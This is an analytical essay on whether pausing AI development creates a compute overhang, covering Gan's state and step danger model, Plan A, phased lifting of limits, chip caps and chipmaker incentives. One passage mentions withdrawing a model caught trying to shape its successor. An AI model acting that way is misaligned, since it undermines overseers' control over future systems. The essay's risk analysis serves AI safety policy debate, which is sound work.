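Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* applies this to the six-month pause the 2023 letter asked for. Such a pause would hardly slow hardware progress, so it would replace six months of gradual AI progress with one leap at the end.

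### How large the jump would be

Gan's 18-month scenario, which ends with AI that outperforms top experts, gives some idea of the size. Suppose developers stop for a year at the start:

1. Compute doubles every six months whether or not anyone is training with it, so after 12 months a company has four times as much.
2. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, because extra chips help less and less. Research therefore resumes twice as fast.
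3. The company now needs about 11 months for progress that would have taken 18, so it reaches the final level only 5.2 months late.

A one-year pause therefore produces a net delay of about five months. The table applies the same calculation to pauses of other lengths and shows how much smaller the effect would be if compute grew more slowly during the pause.

| Length of the halt | Compute at the end | Research speed at the end | Research speed if compute doubles only once a year |
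|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 4 times | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 24 months | 16 times | 4 times | 2 times |
| 36 months | 64 times | 8 times | 2.8 times |

After a two-week halt like OpenAI's first one, a company would have about 5% more compute, which nobody would notice. After a pause of several years, the increase would be much larger. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* criticises Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal in which the United States and China would hold back software progress from about 2030 but keep building data centres. Compute would grow roughly 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040.

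The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes AI-driven AI research about five times as fast. At that rate, if the deal collapsed in 2033, progress that would have taken a year could take two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the same progress could take less than a day. Gan instead assumes that research speed grows with the square root of compute, which gives about five weeks for a 2033 collapse. Both rates are judgments, so the range is more useful than either estimate.

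Unused ideas would also accumulate during a pause. Under Plan A, companies would publish their new algorithms and an international body would decide which were too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could adopt all the forbidden ones at once. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* similarly finds that if powerful AI is close, pausing software improvements can greatly raise the top speed of later progress, partly because developers could run more AI researchers from the first day.

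How much a sudden jump in AI progress after a pause matters depends on how dangerous AI would have been anyway. Forethought points out that someone who thinks extinction is 99% likely without a deal loses little if everything happens faster, while someone who puts the risk at 10% because they expect slow progress has much more to lose.

### Two sources of danger

Faster progress after a pause isn't necessarily more dangerous overall. Gan separates two kinds of danger:

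- State danger comes from keeping a model in use. It grows with time, because every month gives the model another chance to do something disastrous.
- Step danger comes from advancing to a stronger model whose behaviour nobody knows yet. It grows with the distance gained.

The distinction is Bostrom's, and Toby Ord calls the second kind "transition risk", as Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) notes. Gan compares the two to two dangers of mountain climbing. Thin air does more harm the longer a climber stays high up, while the risk of a fall depends on how far the climber goes.

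If safety researchers learn nothing, the danger in any month is

state danger + (step danger × speed).

Suppose a company doubles its speed. Each month then carries twice the step danger, but the company needs half as many months, so the total step danger stays the same. The company also spends half as long at each level, which halves the total state danger, so hurrying is safer on these assumptions.

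A 12-month pause at the start of the scenario lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 70%, even if nobody learns anything during it. Waiting adds only 0.028 to the total danger (the sum of the monthly dangers), because the first model is fairly harmless. After the pause, the company has more compute, so it passes through the dangerous later levels faster, which reduces the total by 0.201.

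A later pause keeps a more dangerous model in use. By month 12.8, the model is nearly ten times as dangerous per month as the first one, and keeping it in use for a year adds as much risk as the company avoids by hurrying afterwards. A pause that starts after that raises the risk. If the whole period lasts 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the turning point comes at month 30, and a pause at the start lowers the risk by only 2.3 percentage points.

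If nobody learns anything about safety, a steady slowdown does worse than an early pause. Cutting capability research from 50% of companies' compute to 7.7% then raises the risk by 5.4 points, because companies spend longer at every capability level, including the most dangerous ones. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, both policies can lower the risk a great deal, so the comparison is useful mainly for showing the effect of time alone.

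### If danger rises faster than speed

The odd result depends on the danger of each step being proportional to speed. That assumption would be wrong if a company in a hurry also became more careless. People need time to test a model, understand its failures and fix them. Researchers took about three months to explain one incident involving Mythos 5. A company that trained new models twice as fast would have half as long for this work on each one. AI assistants might also speed up testing, but nobody knows whether they would speed it up as much as training.

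The result changes if the monthly danger from these steps rises with the square of speed, so that going twice as fast makes each step twice as dangerous. Gan doesn't calculate this case, but with the other numbers unchanged, the same early pause would raise the risk from 75% to about 78%. The pause stops helping once the monthly danger rises with speed to the power of about 1.65. So the overhang worry applies again even if haste makes each step only moderately more dangerous.

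Two other assumptions favour the early pause. One is that stronger models are much more dangerous to keep in use. If all models were equally dangerous, the pause would always add risk, because the whole period would last 5.2 months longer. The other is that the danger ends when AI outperforms top experts, so a company that reaches that point sooner counts as reducing risk. That reduction deserves little weight if such AI would still be dangerous.

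### Pausing just before the danger

Many people who worry about an overhang would still pause, but later. Astral Codex Ten describes a "surgical pause", in which developers stop shortly before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers have the best models to study. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also argues that slowing down late is worth more, because the risks of haste are greater by then and smarter AI can help with the safety work. Bostrom's plan to reach AGI quickly and then pause rests on similar reasoning.

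One difficulty is that developers may not know when they are close. Another, according to Gan's figures, is that researchers have to learn a lot during a late pause for it to be worthwhile. At the assumed productivity, and ignoring growth in compute, an extra month's pause stops being worthwhile at month 15.9 if safety research keeps its usual 5% of compute. The limit moves to month 16.7 if safety research also gets the chips from capability research, and to month 14.8 if all the compute goes to customers. By month 18, the chance of catastrophe within a single month would be about 70% whether developers stayed at the level reached or continued at the same pace.

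A company could reduce this problem by withdrawing its newest model during the pause. AI Futures Project recommends this when a company catches a model doing something clearly misaligned, such as trying to shape its successor. Most moratorium proposals leave existing models running, which is sensible for an early pause but would preserve much of the danger in a late one. If the model were withdrawn, though, customers would lose a product, and safety researchers would lose an assistant unless they could keep using it under tight control.

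### Whether developers would catch up

The overhang argument assumes that AI would quickly return to the path it would have followed without the pause. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for this pattern in several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which stood still for most of the period between 1939 and 1963 while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. After somebody put a jet engine in a car, the record rose very quickly for two years, but it never quite returned to the old trend.

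That is a reason not to treat a jump as certain, but the evidence is weaker than several hundred graphs might suggest. Outside events have stopped few technologies while their main input kept improving, so there were few chances to see an overhang. A reader of the AI Impacts post also pointed out that progress in most technologies is limited by research on the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited by compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause.

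A better reason to doubt a full catch-up is that developers learn by building. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* suggests that a training run of 10^28 FLOP would go better if the company had done one of 10^27 a year earlier. A company that had trained no large models for three years might waste much of its new compute. It would also have missed the revenue, data and recruits that each new model brings. Progress after a pause would probably fall somewhere between a full catch-up and resuming at the old speed, but the post doesn't estimate where.

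### Lifting the pause gradually

Governments could prevent a sudden jump by raising the limit on research compute in steps and testing the models at each step. Suppose a year's pause leaves companies with four times as much compute as the limit allows. If the limit then doubled every three months while supply doubled every six, the limit would catch up with supply after another year. If the limit doubled only every six months, progress would continue at its old speed, a year late, and companies would never use the overhang.

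A pause may not end as planned. AI Impacts' post on the cruxes lists several ways it could stop suddenly: a law expires, a court strikes it down, or a government panics about a foreign rival, which is the ending Belrose predicted. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of that plan's co-authors, cites an estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously weakening within ten years.

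Two earlier research pauses ended a little more encouragingly. American scientists temporarily stopped experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, then replaced the ban with strict guidelines. Reviews of individual projects likewise replaced the 2014 halt in virus research. But no rival country forced either pause to end, and if an AI treaty collapsed, nobody would be left to run such reviews.

Ending a pause gradually would also mean dealing with more competitors. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord warns that a moratorium could leave many developers "crowded just below the threshold", all ready to race when it lifts.

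### Capping the chips instead

An agreement could limit chip production, as the draft by Scher and colleagues allows, so that there would be less compute to release when the pause ended. Plan A favors continuing to build compute so that developers can use safer methods that need more of it, such as having models write out their reasoning in ordinary language. Compute is also easier to guard than algorithms, which a secret project could steal.

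One proposal would put new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, where the other side could easily destroy them, to limit the danger if the deal collapsed. Forethought doubts that either government would destroy the other's data centres, because each would expect to lose its own in return. It leans towards capping hardware first, because countries can build more chips if the cap proves unnecessary, but would be very reluctant to destroy valuable chips they already had.

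A cap would hurt safety researchers, who could use some of the extra chips, and it wouldn't address the ideas stored up during the pause. It is still the most direct remedy for the jump that follows a long pause. If the pause lasts only a few months, the jump is probably too small to justify a cap.

### More time or smoother progress

Some supporters would accept a jump when a pause ends in exchange for more time overall. One of them, who co-wrote Plan A, worries a great deal about overhang but still guesses that the chance of a great future is 20% with no slowdown, 50% with a crude ten-year slowdown and 95% with a well-run version of Plan A.

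The months just before AI becomes dangerous may be the most useful ones for research. Models at that point are most like the ones people need to control, and they can do more of the research. A pause that adds months early on but removes some of these later ones could leave researchers worse off.

In Gan's scenario, AI developed at full speed spends about 15 months in the lower half of the capability range and 2.9 months in the upper half. If development pauses for a year at the start, it spends about 21 months in the lower half and 2.1 in the upper. Researchers gain six months with weaker models and lose about three and a half weeks with stronger ones. The pause therefore harms research only if they learn more than about 7.5 times as much in a month with the stronger models as in a month with the weaker ones. That condition seems hard to meet for a one-year pause, although a longer pause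 would take away more of the time with stronger models.

### What chipmakers would do

All these estimates assume that chip supply keeps growing. A halt might slow that growth, since AI is one of the main markets for graphics chips and the only market for some specialised ones. Investors might also lose interest in AI.

In the first year or two, a fall in investment would make little difference to the supply of chips. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) reports that a new chip factory takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, has already sold its capacity for the newest generation through 2028. In late 2025 its chief executive said demand was about three times what it could produce. AI companies would also still want chips to serve customers. Anthropic, for example, had to tighten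 limits on Claude use at busy times because it was short of compute.

Chipmakers might react more strongly to a pause that they expected to last. After the pandemic, they expanded to meet orders that turned out to be inflated, and lost money. TSMC and the main memory makers then invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, despite the excitement over ChatGPT. TSMC's chief executive has said he is "very nervous" about whether AI demand is real. A pause could persuade companies like his to shelve new factories, but this would reduce the supply of chips only several years later. A one-year pause could therefore end with nearly the full overhang and be followed by a shortage, while a five-year pause might leave much less compute than today's growth rate suggests.

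The share of chip orders that customers can cancel and the share of compute used for training and experiments would help most to settle this, but companies mostly keep these figures private. If most chips serve paying customers, a halt to training would remove less of the demand for new ones. During a pause, spending on new factories by TSMC and the three big memory makers (Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron) would show whether later supply was likely to fall.

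Rental prices would show more quickly whether spare chips were being used. In spring 2026 an H100, a chip from 2023, cost more to rent than it had several years earlier, according to CNAS. If that price held during a pause, customers would be renting the spare chips, and developers would have to take them back before training with them. If it collapsed, chipmakers would probably cut investment, but a large stock of idle chips would be ready for use when the pause ended.
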